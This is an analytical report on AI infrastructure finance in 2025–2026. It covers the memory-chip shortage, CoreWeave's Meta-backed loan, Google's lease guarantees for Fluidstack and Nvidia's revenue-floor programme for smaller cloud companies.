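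Other causes made the shortage worse. Memory manufacturers cut production in 2023, after prices collapsed, which may have left them with fewer lines ready to expand. But the cuts cannot explain the timing, because there were still 9.5 weeks of DRAM in stock in July 2025. Cloud companies then placed large orders, and by early December there were three weeks' worth, 80% less than a year earlier, according to Burch.

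Burch also blames American trade policy. In the summer of 2025, companies kept less memory in reserve because they were uncertain about tariffs, which left them exposed when prices rose. Samsung and SK Hynix usually sell old equipment to low-cost manufacturers, but they stored it instead because they feared American retaliation if it ended up with companies linked to China.

Once the shortage began, stockpiling made it worse. Buyers of phone memory held 12 to 14 weeks of stock in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026). If a phone maker raises its stock from 8 weeks to 13 during one quarter, it buys 18 weeks of memory in 13 weeks, or 38% more than it uses. Its purchases fall back once it has built up that stock, so some of the demand in 2026 was for memory that buyers would otherwise have bought in later quarters.

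Manufacturers' move to newer products also contributed to the shortage. In October 2025 the scarcest memory was DDR4, an older type they were phasing out. New AI servers mostly use newer memory, so AI affected DDR4 only indirectly, by giving manufacturers a more profitable use for the same factories.

It is less clear whether manufacturers are holding back supply. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading companies to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters, while TrendForce expects shipments to grow. Both could be true if Han's sources buy on the open market, where less supply is left after long-term contracts are filled.

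Burch goes further and suggests that OpenAI may be buying up memory to stop people from running AI models on their own devices. Burch bases this on a calculation that OpenAI needs less than 30% of the wafers it "contracted" for. But the letters of intent were not an order, so there is no surplus to explain. Buying up memory would also raise the cost of OpenAI's own data centres. A better explanation is ordinary competition for scarce memory, in which the cloud companies' orders were the main cause of the price rise, and low stocks and stockpiling made it so fast.

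### New factories

All three large manufacturers are adding capacity. SK Hynix expected its new site to begin operating in February 2027, according to Burch. Micron said in December 2025 that it had moved up the first wafers from its Idaho factory to mid-2027 (MarketBeat, 2025). TrendForce reported in July 2026 that Samsung's new factories were coming online. Factories take time to reach full output after their first wafers, and Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, expects meaningful new supply only in 2027–2028. China also plans new capacity, most of it within two years.

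Micron's chief financial officer attributes its higher spending to the long contracts, which show how much customers will want. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second, with most of the increase going on buildings. The contracts are a better guide for this spending than Nvidia's orders are for TSMC's, since some run to 2031 while nearly all of Nvidia's commitments end by January 2029. Still, Micron was already speeding up its Idaho project in 2025, and its gross margin of 87% is a strong reason to expand even without the contracts. They probably made Micron build more than it otherwise would have, but it is hard to say by how much.

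Phone and PC makers will still be waiting for cheaper memory after the new factories open. IDC expects the new capacity to serve AI and other servers first, and prices to ease only in the second half of 2028. Some in the industry expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030. Each new generation of HBM also needs more wafer area per bit, so the new capacity used for HBM will produce less memory than it would have a few years ago.

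### Could the shortage turn into a glut?

TrendForce now sees an oversupply of flash memory. It expects flash prices to be flat or down by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to fall from the second quarter, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). In early 2026 it had expected flash contract prices to rise 55–60% in a quarter, and Samsung had been converting flash lines to DRAM, which should have kept flash scarce. DRAM is still in short supply, but TrendForce thinks its price may stop rising in the second half of 2027.

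The DRAM shortage could turn into a glut, because high prices are funding new factories in Asia and the United States while reducing demand from phone and PC makers. If AI demand also slows in 2028, the new factories will open into a weak market. Matsuoka calculates that the use of AI models, measured in tokens, has to roughly double every year for four years for new data centres to earn back their cost, and puts the probability of a crash at 25%. That probability is a judgement, but the timing matters. Matsuoka considers the data centres due in 2028 and 2029 the most exposed, and they would also buy much of the new factories' output.

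Micron's management disagrees and expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. It says it cannot see when supply will catch up. Management has an interest in saying so, because customers who fear a long shortage sign longer contracts, but those customers have also put down $32 billion.

If a glut did come, the contracts would shift part of the loss to the cloud companies, which would have to pay for the agreed volumes or lose their deposits. Micron's protection is smaller than the $150 billion suggests, because that sum is spread over roughly five years and equals only about two and a half quarters of sales at the level Micron forecasts for the current quarter. Micron expects the agreements to bring in at least 35% of its revenue to 2030, which would be well over $300 billion if sales stayed at that level. Both figures can be right only if the $150 billion counts minimum payments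 far below today's prices, or if Micron's revenue falls a great deal. Micron may have to sell at least half of its output to 2030 at whatever the market price is then. In a glut, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC would lose much of what they gained in 2026, while phone and PC makers would pay less, especially those that had not signed long contracts at the top of the market.

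## CoreWeave's loan backed by Meta: how a strong buyer lowers the cost of capital

Cloud companies could leave billions of dollars in deposits with Micron because they had the cash. A neocloud usually doesn't, so it has to borrow most of what it spends on machines, and its lenders want to know who will pay to rent them. In March 2026 CoreWeave arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion at about 5.9%, when its unsecured debt cost about 10%. It got the lower rate because Meta would be paying the rent.

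### Why a rich buyer can carry more risk

The usual defence of large buyers begins with their steady cash flow. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres with money their businesses already earn, while neoclouds have to use someone else's money, as Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) puts it. The four have less cash to spare than they used to, but advertising, software and shopping would still bring in money if AI disappointed.

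CoreWeave has little room for a disappointing year. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 168% and its chief executive called it a "breakout quarter". Yet the company lost $709 million, with operating income of $207 million and an interest bill of $846 million, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

Steady income also makes borrowing cheap. Meta's five-year bonds yielded about 5.0% when CoreWeave took out its loan. At that rate, Meta would pay $500 million a year in interest on $10 billion of debt, while CoreWeave would pay about $1 billion if it borrowed the same amount without security.

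A large company can also move rented machines to other work. Suppose Meta rents 100 units of compute for its AI lab but needs only 70. It can use the other 30 for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. If those units earn half as much there as Meta had planned, it loses the value of 15 units. A neocloud with 30 idle units has no such business, so it loses their full value until it finds another tenant.

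Finally, a large company can survive losing a customer. CoreWeave earned 67% of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft, so it might not have survived Microsoft's departure. Bitcoin miners had no strong customer, and lenders financed their machines on the assumption that the machines would earn enough to repay the debt. When the price of bitcoin fell in 2022, the machines lost both their income and their resale value, as TheEnergyMag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi* (2026) recounts.

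These strengths protect much better against trouble at one company than against a general fall in demand for AI, when Meta would have idle GPUs of its own and would struggle to use CoreWeave's as well.

### What CoreWeave pledged

The borrower is CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, a separate company that CoreWeave set up for this project. It pledged almost everything it owns, including the GPU servers and the customer contract, and its owner pledged all its shares in the company. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the filing that describes the loan, does not name the customer. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the contracts were with Meta and worth at least $19 billion. By April, Meta had committed $35.2 billion to CoreWeave through 2032, though not all of that backs this loan.

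CoreWeave itself is liable to the lenders only if it commits fraud, wilfully damages the project, misuses the pledged assets or puts the borrower into bankruptcy. If the project earns too little to repay the loan, the lenders have no claim on CoreWeave's other assets.

CoreWeave had fully guaranteed its earlier loans of this type, according to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, a close reading of the loan agreement that recommends betting against CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. Yet lenders valued Meta's promise more, and the loan backed by Meta was the first to get an investment-grade rating. Moody's rated that loan A3 and CoreWeave itself B1, far below investment grade.

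### When the money arrives and who gets paid first

CoreWeave can draw the loan in stages until June 2027 and has to repay it by March 2032. CoreWeave said it can borrow about $7.5 billion at first, and up to $8.5 billion as the machines reach steady operation. It pays a fee of 0.5% a year on the undrawn amount.

CoreWeave can draw on the loan for GPUs only once they are in the data centre, it has certified that it has tested them, and the customer has accepted them in writing. The lenders then pay 90% of the cost, including installation, plus certain fees. Until then, CoreWeave has to pay for the servers some other way, such as with credit from the manufacturer, and it bears the cost if the building is late.

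Once Meta starts paying, the money goes into controlled accounts. It first covers electricity and other running costs, then interest and repayments, then reserves. CoreWeave gets what is left. If CoreWeave goes bankrupt, or breaches the contract badly enough that Meta could terminate it, the cash stays in the accounts, so the lenders can protect themselves before a payment is missed.

### Two ratios that decide how much a neocloud can borrow

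Loan-to-value is the size of a loan divided by the value of the assets behind it, so a $900 million loan on $1 billion of servers has a loan-to-value of 90%. Nishball and colleagues say 70–80% is typical for GPU loans, so 90% is generous.

A 90% loan is especially generous because GPUs lose value quickly. If CoreWeave borrowed $900 million against $1 billion of servers and repaid it in five equal annual payments at 5.9%, it would pay $213 million a year and still owe $571 million after two years. If the servers had lost half their value by then, the loan-to-value would be 114%. Selling them would not fully repay the lenders, so the lenders are relying on the rent. With a 70% loan, the loan-to-value would be 89%.

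The debt service coverage ratio divides a project's cash, after running costs, by the interest and repayments due in the same period. In the example, $256 million of cash against $213 million of payments gives a ratio of 1.20. The cash could fall by almost 17% and still cover the payments.

CoreWeave's loan requires a ratio of at least 1.15 from mid-2027. The projected ratio must also be at least 1.20 before cash can go to CoreWeave, according to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*. If downtime cuts the cash in the example to $250 million, the ratio falls to 1.17 and CoreWeave receives nothing, even though the project has $37 million more than it owes. At $241 million the ratio is 1.13, below the required 1.15, and CoreWeave may have to put in its own money to prevent a default.

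A lower interest rate lets the same rent support a larger loan, which may matter to a neocloud as much as the savings on interest. The table's figures are for a five-year loan on servers assumed to cost $1 billion and earn $256 million a year after running costs.

| Interest rate | Coverage required | Largest loan | Neocloud's own money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.9% | 1.20 | about $900 million | about $100 million |
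| 8% | 1.35 | about $760 million | about $240 million |
| 10% | 1.20 | about $810 million | about $190 million |

The row at 8% roughly describes a secured loan with weaker customers, which is close to what CoreWeave's lenders do. According to *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan, and Whose Risk Under It* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), one of the company's older loans covers 90% of the cost for one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% for the next, reportedly OpenAI's.

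### What Meta's promise saved

Borrowing at 5.9% instead of 10% saves CoreWeave about $350 million a year on the full $8.5 billion. The annual saving shrinks as CoreWeave repays the loan. Based on the 3.14-year average loan life that the filing uses to set the fixed rate, the total saving is about $1.1 billion.

Nishball and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of 0.9 points over Meta's own bonds to CoreWeave's execution risk, the chance that it fails to install or run the machines properly. On the full loan, that gap costs CoreWeave about $77 million a year. In their model of a neocloud's finances, raising the cost of funds from 5.62% to 10% cuts the pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. A neocloud that paid the higher rate would have to charge more or earn very little. Competition for customers like Meta probably leads neoclouds to pass on some of the saving as lower rents, but the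 contract prices are not public.

The $350 million isn't all due to Meta, because the loan is also secured by chips, unlike CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. CoreWeave's other loans in 2026 help separate the effect of Meta's backing from that of the chips. Each is priced as a margin over SOFR, a benchmark based on the cost of overnight loans secured by US government debt.

| Loan | Amount | Customers behind it | Margin over SOFR | Rating |
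| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 points | A3 |
| May | $3.1 billion | Reportedly OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian AI company | 4.50 points | Ba2 |
| August | $2.6 billion | Contracts averaging about three years | 5.50 points | Ba2 |
| December | $4.35 billion | Meta | 3.00 points | Investment grade |

The May figure comes from TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave's New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*. Friedman points out in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that CoreWeave, the lead banks and the general design were the same as in March. But the customers were weaker, and the margin was 2.25 points higher. On $8.5 billion, that difference would cost about $190 million a year. By this measure, a little over half of the $350 million comes from having Meta as the customer, and most of the rest comes from securing the loan with chips and contracts.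 Meta's part may be larger, because the lenders in May also wanted a higher coverage ratio, which should have lowered the rate.

CoreWeave's June bonds were issued at a yield of 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reported that yields on the company's bonds went above 15% in mid-October. In November, CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt at such rates. Weeks later, it borrowed another $4.35 billion against a Meta contract at 3 points over SOFR, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion of the loan. The margin had risen by 0.75 points since March, while the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured debt had risen by about five points since June.

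CoreWeave's other lenders may have paid for part of the Meta-backed loan's lower interest rate. Two weeks after the March loan, CoreWeave sold unsecured notes at 9.75%, so the loan's good rating had not visibly lowered the company's own borrowing costs. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* explains why it might raise them. Each secured loan puts more of CoreWeave's best contracts out of reach of its unsecured lenders, who depend on whatever cash is left over. The October sell-off doesn't prove that secured loans have this effect, because it had other causes too, including a general rise in interest rates.

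### Google's guarantees for Fluidstack

Google has used its credit to finance buildings it doesn't rent. Fluidstack, the small company through which Anthropic rents data centres, could not have persuaded lenders on its own that it would pay rent for ten years, so Google promised to cover part of the rent if Fluidstack did not pay. The owners of the buildings relied on that promise to borrow.

TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner, announced the largest of the early deals in August 2025. Fluidstack agreed to pay about $6.7 billion to lease more than 360 megawatts for ten years at TeraWulf's site in New York State. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion and received warrants, which are rights to buy shares, for about 73 million TeraWulf shares, roughly 14% of the company. In September, Fluidstack leased 168 megawatts in Texas from another miner, Cipher, for about $3 billion over ten years. Google guaranteed $1.4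 billion and received warrants for about 5.4% of Cipher.

Fluidstack is the tenant in both leases. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would build data centres with Fluidstack in New York and Texas. In December it was named alongside Fluidstack in a third deal, with the miner Hut 8 in Louisiana. Google guaranteed the rent for the full 15 years of that 245-megawatt lease, which is worth about $7 billion.

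Suppose Fluidstack stopped paying TeraWulf after two years, with about $5.4 billion of rent still to come. If TeraWulf found a new tenant at 40% less, it would be about $2.1 billion short, and Google's guarantee would cover the shortfall if the full $3.2 billion still applied. If TeraWulf found no new tenant, Google would pay $3.2 billion and TeraWulf would lose the rest. TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion for the project, the same amount as the guarantee, so the guarantee would protect its lenders well but not its shareholders.

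Google was well paid for this guarantee. TeraWulf's shares traded at about $9 later that August, which made Google's 73 million shares worth around $660 million, or a fifth of the sum it had guaranteed. But if demand for AI collapsed, those shares would probably fall at the same time as Google had to pay the rent.

Meta pays monthly rent for compute it intends to use. Under its guarantee, Google pays only if the tenant fails, but it may then have to pay for a building it never planned to occupy. Nvidia also guarantees other companies' payments, partly to sell chips.

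### The risk has to go somewhere

The main objection to these deals is that they don't reduce the risk of an AI slump. If demand falls in 2029, Meta still owes CoreWeave rent for machines it may not need, so Meta takes the loss instead of the lenders. The ratings agency KBRA (2026) describes how leases, purchase commitments and guarantees that don't appear as debt are changing the credit profiles of seven large companies, including Meta, Google and Nvidia.

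Part of the $350 million in extra interest on unsecured debt compensates lenders for the risk of default. If lenders expected to lose 60 cents on each dollar when a neocloud failed, an extra 4.1 points of interest would cover an extra default risk of about 7% a year. Moving that risk to Meta lowers the interest bill, but it gives Meta an obligation that has some value and that it will have to honour in a slump.

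Part of the saving is probably real, because Meta, unlike CoreWeave's lenders, can put unwanted GPUs to other uses. Lenders also save effort because, as Nishball and colleagues explain, a bank relying on a hyperscaler's promise doesn't need to forecast demand for tokens or judge which chips will last. If part of the 10% compensated lenders for uncertainty about a new business, Meta's promise removed that part without creating an equal loss for Meta.

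The CoreWeave contract is also small for Meta. It is worth $35.2 billion through 2032, which averages roughly $5 billion a year, or less than 4% of Meta's capital spending in 2026. The concern is the combined total of many such commitments, because an AI slump would make them all expensive at once.

CoreWeave still carries some of the risk. Meta has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers, a point Cape Fear Advisors stresses. If the machines are late, CoreWeave gets no rent, and too much downtime leads to deductions. Delays have already affected another CoreWeave loan, one backed by OpenAI's contract. In December 2025, its lenders postponed the first coverage test to October 2027 to fit the later delivery dates. CoreWeave also owns the machines when the contract ends, so it bears the loss if they are then worth little.

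### Why lenders want five-year contracts

Lenders prefer five-year contracts backed by a hyperscaler because the rent over five years can repay the whole loan, so they don't have to guess the resale value of used GPUs. This preference leaves little finance for neoclouds that serve small customers.

A new neocloud can easily get stuck because it needs a customer before it can borrow, money for deposits on the machines before a customer will sign, and both a customer and a lender before a data centre will rent it space. Signing a hyperscaler solves most of this, but signing twenty startups to one-year contracts doesn't, even if together they pay more per hour.

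The loan terms push capacity towards the biggest buyers. If lenders cover 90% of the cost of servers for a strong customer and 75% for a weaker one, a neocloud with $100 million of its own money can build $1 billion of servers for the first or $400 million for the second. It also pays a higher interest rate when the customer is weaker. Payments on a five-year, $900 million loan are 11% higher at an interest rate of 10% than at 5.9%, and the neocloud has to recover the difference in rent.

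CoreWeave's August loan loosened the rule slightly. It runs for about five years on contracts that average about three (Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026)). If CoreWeave made equal annual payments at about 9%, it would still owe some $1.2 billion of the $2.6 billion after three years, and would have to rent out three-year-old machines again to repay it. Lenders accepted this, but they wanted a full guarantee from CoreWeave, a coverage ratio of at least 1.35 (TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026)) and a margin 3.25 points higher than on the March loan. Some of that increase reflects weaker customers and a worse market, so the shorter contracts alone account for less than 3.25 points.

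Lenders may also run out of strong companies to back these loans. SemiAnalysis expects AI debt to exceed $7 trillion by 2029, and hyperscalers cannot back all of it. If lenders insist on their backing, finance will become scarce again even when there are enough chips, and smaller customers will be affected first.

### Would the capacity have been built anyway?

Supporters reply that without Meta's promise there would be no machines to share out. CoreWeave had no profits to pay for them. It could raise some unsecured debt in the spring of 2026, but probably not another $8.5 billion at 10%, and by autumn it was unwilling to pay the going rate to borrow unsecured at all. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected more neoclouds to borrow cheaply in this way and thought financing should not hold back their growth.

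The loan matters to everyone else if it gave the world more compute, which depends on what was scarce. Nishball and colleagues say that a shortage of data centres limited AI compute in 2025, and that chip production limited it by early 2026. If CoreWeave had not bought Nvidia's GPUs in 2026, another customer would have taken them, quite possibly Meta itself, so the loan mostly affected who owned and ran them. It may still have got them working sooner, because CoreWeave had space and power ready.

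The reply is stronger for Google's guarantees. In 2025, TeraWulf and Cipher had sites with electricity, which the industry lacked, but they needed money to turn bitcoin mines into AI data centres. Without Google, they would have had to find a tenant that lenders trusted more than Fluidstack. Other AI companies wanted such sites, so some of the conversions would have happened anyway, but Google's guarantees probably brought them forward.

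Customers without Meta's credit can get CoreWeave to build for them by paying early. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in 2026 customers prepaid on 70% of CoreWeave's deals, some up to the full value of the contract, and that the company expected $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months. An AI startup that has just raised a lot of money can do this, but its investors expect much more than a 10% return, so financing the same servers costs the startup far more than it costs Meta.

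## Nvidia's revenue floor for smaller cloud companies

Neoclouds with many small customers on short contracts struggle to borrow because nobody has promised to pay for the later years. On 1 July 2026 Nvidia announced a programme that gives them a minimum income, or floor. For about six years, Nvidia will rent a neocloud's GPUs at preset prices if other customers don't want them. In return, Nvidia takes a share of whatever the neocloud earns above the floor.

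### The agreement with CoreWeave

Nvidia had already made a similar promise to CoreWeave. Under an agreement that runs from September 2025 to April 2032, Nvidia has to buy any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Deal Gives CoreWeave a $6.3 Billion Utilization Backstop Through 2032*. The promise was worth $6.3 billion, or a little under $1 billion a year. That was about a fifth of the roughly $30 billion in customer contracts CoreWeave had at the time.

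Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* notes that CoreWeave gives Nvidia a friendly route to customers and competes with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all design their own chips. It adds that Nvidia invested another $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026.

The 2026 programme offers this protection to much smaller companies and charges them for it. Nvidia named two of the first partners, both Australian. Sharon AI, a neocloud, is installing up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs, and Firmus is building a 360-megawatt campus in Batam, Indonesia, for up to 170,000 GPUs.

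### How Nvidia and the neocloud split the rent

Nvidia and its partners have not disclosed the revenue split, so Nishball and colleagues worked through an example with terms they considered realistic. In it, customers pay $6.75 an hour for a GB300 on a one-year contract. The floor in the first year is $3.68, and the neocloud keeps all of its income up to that level. Nvidia takes 40% of the remaining $3.07, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps the other $1.84, for a total of $5.52 an hour.

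The table applies the same terms to other rents.

| Rent customers will pay, per hour | Neocloud receives | Nvidia's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $6.75 | $5.52 | receives $1.23 |
| $5.00 | $4.47 | receives $0.53 |
| $3.68 | $3.68 | receives nothing |
| $2.50 | $3.68 | pays $3.68 and can recover $2.50 by renting the GPU out |

Nvidia is in effect selling insurance that the neocloud pays for only when rents are high. In the example, Nvidia receives about 18% of the rent over the six years.

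The floor falls as the chips age. It averages $2.36 an hour over the six years in this example, and Nishball and colleagues expect most neoclouds to negotiate a higher one. Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on the company's August earnings call that the promise covers only part of each site. If Nvidia covered 60% of the machines at $3.68, the guaranteed income would average $2.21 an hour across the whole site.

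### What the neocloud earns

| Case modelled by SemiAnalysis | Annual return on the project |
| --- | --- |
| One-year rentals, no floor | 40.7% |
| One-year rentals with the floor | 25.4% |
| Nvidia rents the capacity at the floor price | about zero or slightly negative |

The floor lowers the neocloud's return by about 15 percentage points in a good market. Most neoclouds could not earn the higher return of 40.7%, though, because lenders would not finance the machines without the floor. Their realistic alternatives are a smaller cluster, expensive unsecured debt or no cluster.

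A neocloud that already has a strong long-term customer has no reason to join. Nishball and colleagues put the going rate for a six-year contract at about $4.00 an hour. A neocloud that signed one and also joined the programme would give Nvidia 66 cents an hour on average for protection it did not need. The programme therefore attracts companies without such customers, which are the most likely to need the floor.

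The 25.4% also depends on a six-year forecast of rents. SemiAnalysis has a financial interest in the programme's success, because lenders pay it to examine the neoclouds that apply for these loans.

### Why banks lend when the project earns nothing

A project with a return of zero earns back what it cost, and the lender is paid before the owners. Suppose a neocloud spends $100 million on machines, borrowing $70 million of it at 7.5% and repaying the loan in equal payments over six years. If Nvidia rents all the machines at the floor price and the project's return is zero, the neocloud collects $100 million after running costs. About $89 million of that goes to the lender, including $19 million of interest, which leaves the owners about $11 million of the $30 million they put in.

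The owners would therefore lose nearly two-thirds of their money, so they have a strong reason to find customers before they turn to Nvidia. The lender relies on Nvidia's AA credit rating. Banks test each loan as if Nvidia were renting the capacity, and they want the cash to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments, particularly in the first few years. A floor that starts high and falls helps the neocloud meet this requirement because it collects more of the cash early.

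Nishball and colleagues expect interest rates on these loans to be between the 5.9% CoreWeave paid on its Meta-backed loan and the roughly 10% on its unsecured bonds. Kress stressed that Nvidia was not lending the money itself and that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits." The lenders are independent, but a bank that sizes its loan on Nvidia's promise has less reason to worry about the neocloud's customers.

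The revenue floor does not provide space for the chips, so Nvidia has also guaranteed some data centre leases. These guarantees for AI cloud partners came to $3.5 billion in July, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026).

### Why Nvidia offers the floor

Nvidia wants more kinds of companies to rent GPUs, and for shorter periods, including less than a year. The programme also gives lenders time to learn how to judge neoclouds with many small customers, so that they might eventually lend without Nvidia's help. Kress said the arrangement lets Nvidia "get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

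Nvidia's stronger motive is probably to reduce its dependence on hyperscalers. Amazon and Google can replace some of their Nvidia GPUs with their own chips, which Sharon AI and Firmus cannot do. *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) also describes reducing that dependence as a purpose of the programme. The State of AI calls the programme "a customer diversification program dressed up as a financing product."

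If all 210,000 GPUs in the two announced deals earned Nvidia $1.23 an hour, its revenue share would be about $2.3 billion a year, or 0.5% of its sales at the October quarter's rate.

Nvidia's sales have not yet shifted away from hyperscalers. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold them $60.1 billion of data centre products and sold everyone else $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*. Sales to everyone else had nearly tripled in a year, but their share slipped from 45% to 44% in three months because sales to hyperscalers grew faster. Nvidia expects the other customers to provide about half of its data centre sales in future.

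### Who may rent the chips

Nishball and colleagues wrote in July that a neocloud in the programme could rent to any customer for any length of time. The Wall Street Journal described stricter terms in August. *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reports that Nvidia had told some cloud companies they could rent only to customers it approved, and that it preferred several smaller AI firms to one large buyer. Some cloud companies objected that choosing customers was their own decision.

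Nvidia has a good reason for such a rule. A neocloud can most easily fill a new data centre by renting all of it to one AI lab, and if Nvidia backed neoclouds that did this, startups would be no better off. But the rule also lets Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, decide which AI companies get compute, including companies that might prefer a rival's chips. Some Nvidia employees worried that this would draw the attention of competition authorities. The Next Web reported in *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026) that no regulator had opened an inquiry.

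The Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals, less than two months after the launch. Nvidia disputed this and said the model was "still in place" and evolving because of high demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia stopped signing deals on the old terms while it wrote new ones. In late October, EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* still described such agreements as part of Nvidia's business.

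### What startups have gained so far

Nvidia's deals with Sharon AI and Firmus remained the two largest it had made public. Sharon AI's agreement runs for six years and covers 72 megawatts of new capacity in Australia, according to Tom's Hardware. Sharon AI had raised $1.6 billion from private investors in June to pay for its part, so even with Nvidia's promise, a neocloud still needs to raise a lot of money itself.

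Firmus said it expected $25–30 billion of committed customer contracts in its first six years. If that covered all 170,000 GPUs for the whole period, the average would be $2.80 to $3.36 per GPU-hour. That is below the $4.00 SemiAnalysis assumed for six-year contracts and well below the $6.75 it assumed for one-year rentals. The actual average could be higher if the contracts cover only part of the site or the GPUs arrive in stages. Still, because Firmus expects so much committed revenue, it probably plans to rent much of its capacity on long contracts, which is not what startups were asking for.

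There is little evidence that the programme has given startups more access to compute or better prices. In its announcement, Nvidia named the inference providers Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI as examples of companies that needed capacity quickly. But rents kept rising until November, and SpaceX's price cuts are a more likely cause of the small fall since then, because the programme's first partners were still installing machines or building.

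Even when both sites are full, their effect on rents should be modest. If each GPU counts as 2.5 H100s, as a GB200 does, the two sites would hold about 525,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 1% of the world's compute in late 2026. Suppose 40% of the world's compute is open to bidding and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, as in the earlier example. Putting all the sites' GPUs on the open market would then expand it by 2.5% and lower rents by about 5%.

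Nvidia expects its chips to be in short supply until at least January 2028. During the shortage, the revenue floor mostly changes who gets the chips, as CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan did. Smaller users still gain, because the chips go to a company that may rent them out by the month. They lose part of that gain if the large buyer that missed out rents on the open market instead.

### Paying for the floor in a slump

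Neoclouds will need the floor when demand for compute falls, which is also when they and the hyperscalers will order fewer chips from Nvidia. A rough calculation for the two announced deals shows what this could cost Nvidia.

At an average of $2.36 an hour, renting 210,000 GPUs for six years would cost Nvidia about $26 billion, or $4.3 billion a year. The cost is lower if Nvidia has promised to rent only part of each site, and higher if the neoclouds negotiated higher minimum prices. In late August, Tom's Hardware mentioned $36 billion of commitments, which may include deals that Nvidia has not announced.

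Kress put Nvidia's revenue from Blackwell systems at about $25 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the two sites' 432 megawatts would bring Nvidia about $11 billion in sales and $8 billion in gross profit. If Nvidia had to rent all the capacity, it would lose money overall unless it recovered about 70% of the $26 billion by using the machines or renting them out. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia could earn the same $8 billion from another buyer without guaranteeing anything, so the return on the guarantee has to come from the revenue share and the wider customer base.

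Nvidia could use some of the capacity itself. It had $29 billion of agreements to rent cloud services in July, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, and it could use this capacity to replace some of them as they expire. Renting the machines out would be harder. Nvidia has tried to resell rented compute through its own service, DGX Cloud, but demand stayed low, partly because it charged more than ordinary cloud companies. The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research* reported that Nvidia now uses the service mainly for its own research, though the company denies a change of strategy.

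Reselling at low prices would also push down rents for other neoclouds, some of which would then need payments under their own revenue floors, and would give customers less reason to buy new chips. Leaving the machines idle would avoid this, but Nvidia would recover none of its payments.

Nvidia's newer chips could trigger the floor even without a slump. Nvidia says Vera Rubin produces tokens at one thirty-fifth the cost of the GB300 generation. That is the seller's own figure, but even a much smaller improvement would push down GB300 rents while Nvidia was still guaranteeing them. The floor declines over time, which allows for some of this. How much depends on how fast rents fall, and the industry's forecasts of that since 2023 have been badly wrong in both directions.

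The programme alone would not endanger Nvidia. If sales halved from the October quarter's level and margins held, operating profit would still be about $34 billion a quarter, compared with $4.3 billion a year for the two floors. But Nvidia has other obligations. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* counts guarantees, capacity promises and investments together, including the guarantee for the Ohio campus that OpenAI will use. In a slump, Nvidia would face all of these on top of its commitments to suppliers.

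A growing part of Nvidia's sales depends on this support. Kress expects AI labs that rely on Nvidia's finances to provide about a quarter of its business next year, or about $185 billion on Nvidia's latest forecast. Tunguz (2026) noted in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* that most of the growth in data centre sales in the July quarter came from customers other than hyperscalers. These customers have weaker finances, and he expected Nvidia to extend more credit to sustain them. Kress and Huang say that if a customer failed, others could take over its GPUs, but that helps little when most customers want fewer chips at the same time.

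SemiAnalysis and The Information both compare Nvidia to a central bank, which lends when other lenders will not. But Nvidia would have to pay out of profits that the crisis was shrinking, while a central bank can create money.

Startups on short contracts would fare best, because they could leave after a year or renew at a lower price. The neocloud's owners would lose most of their investment, and Nvidia would pay the floor, bearing a risk that inference providers had refused.

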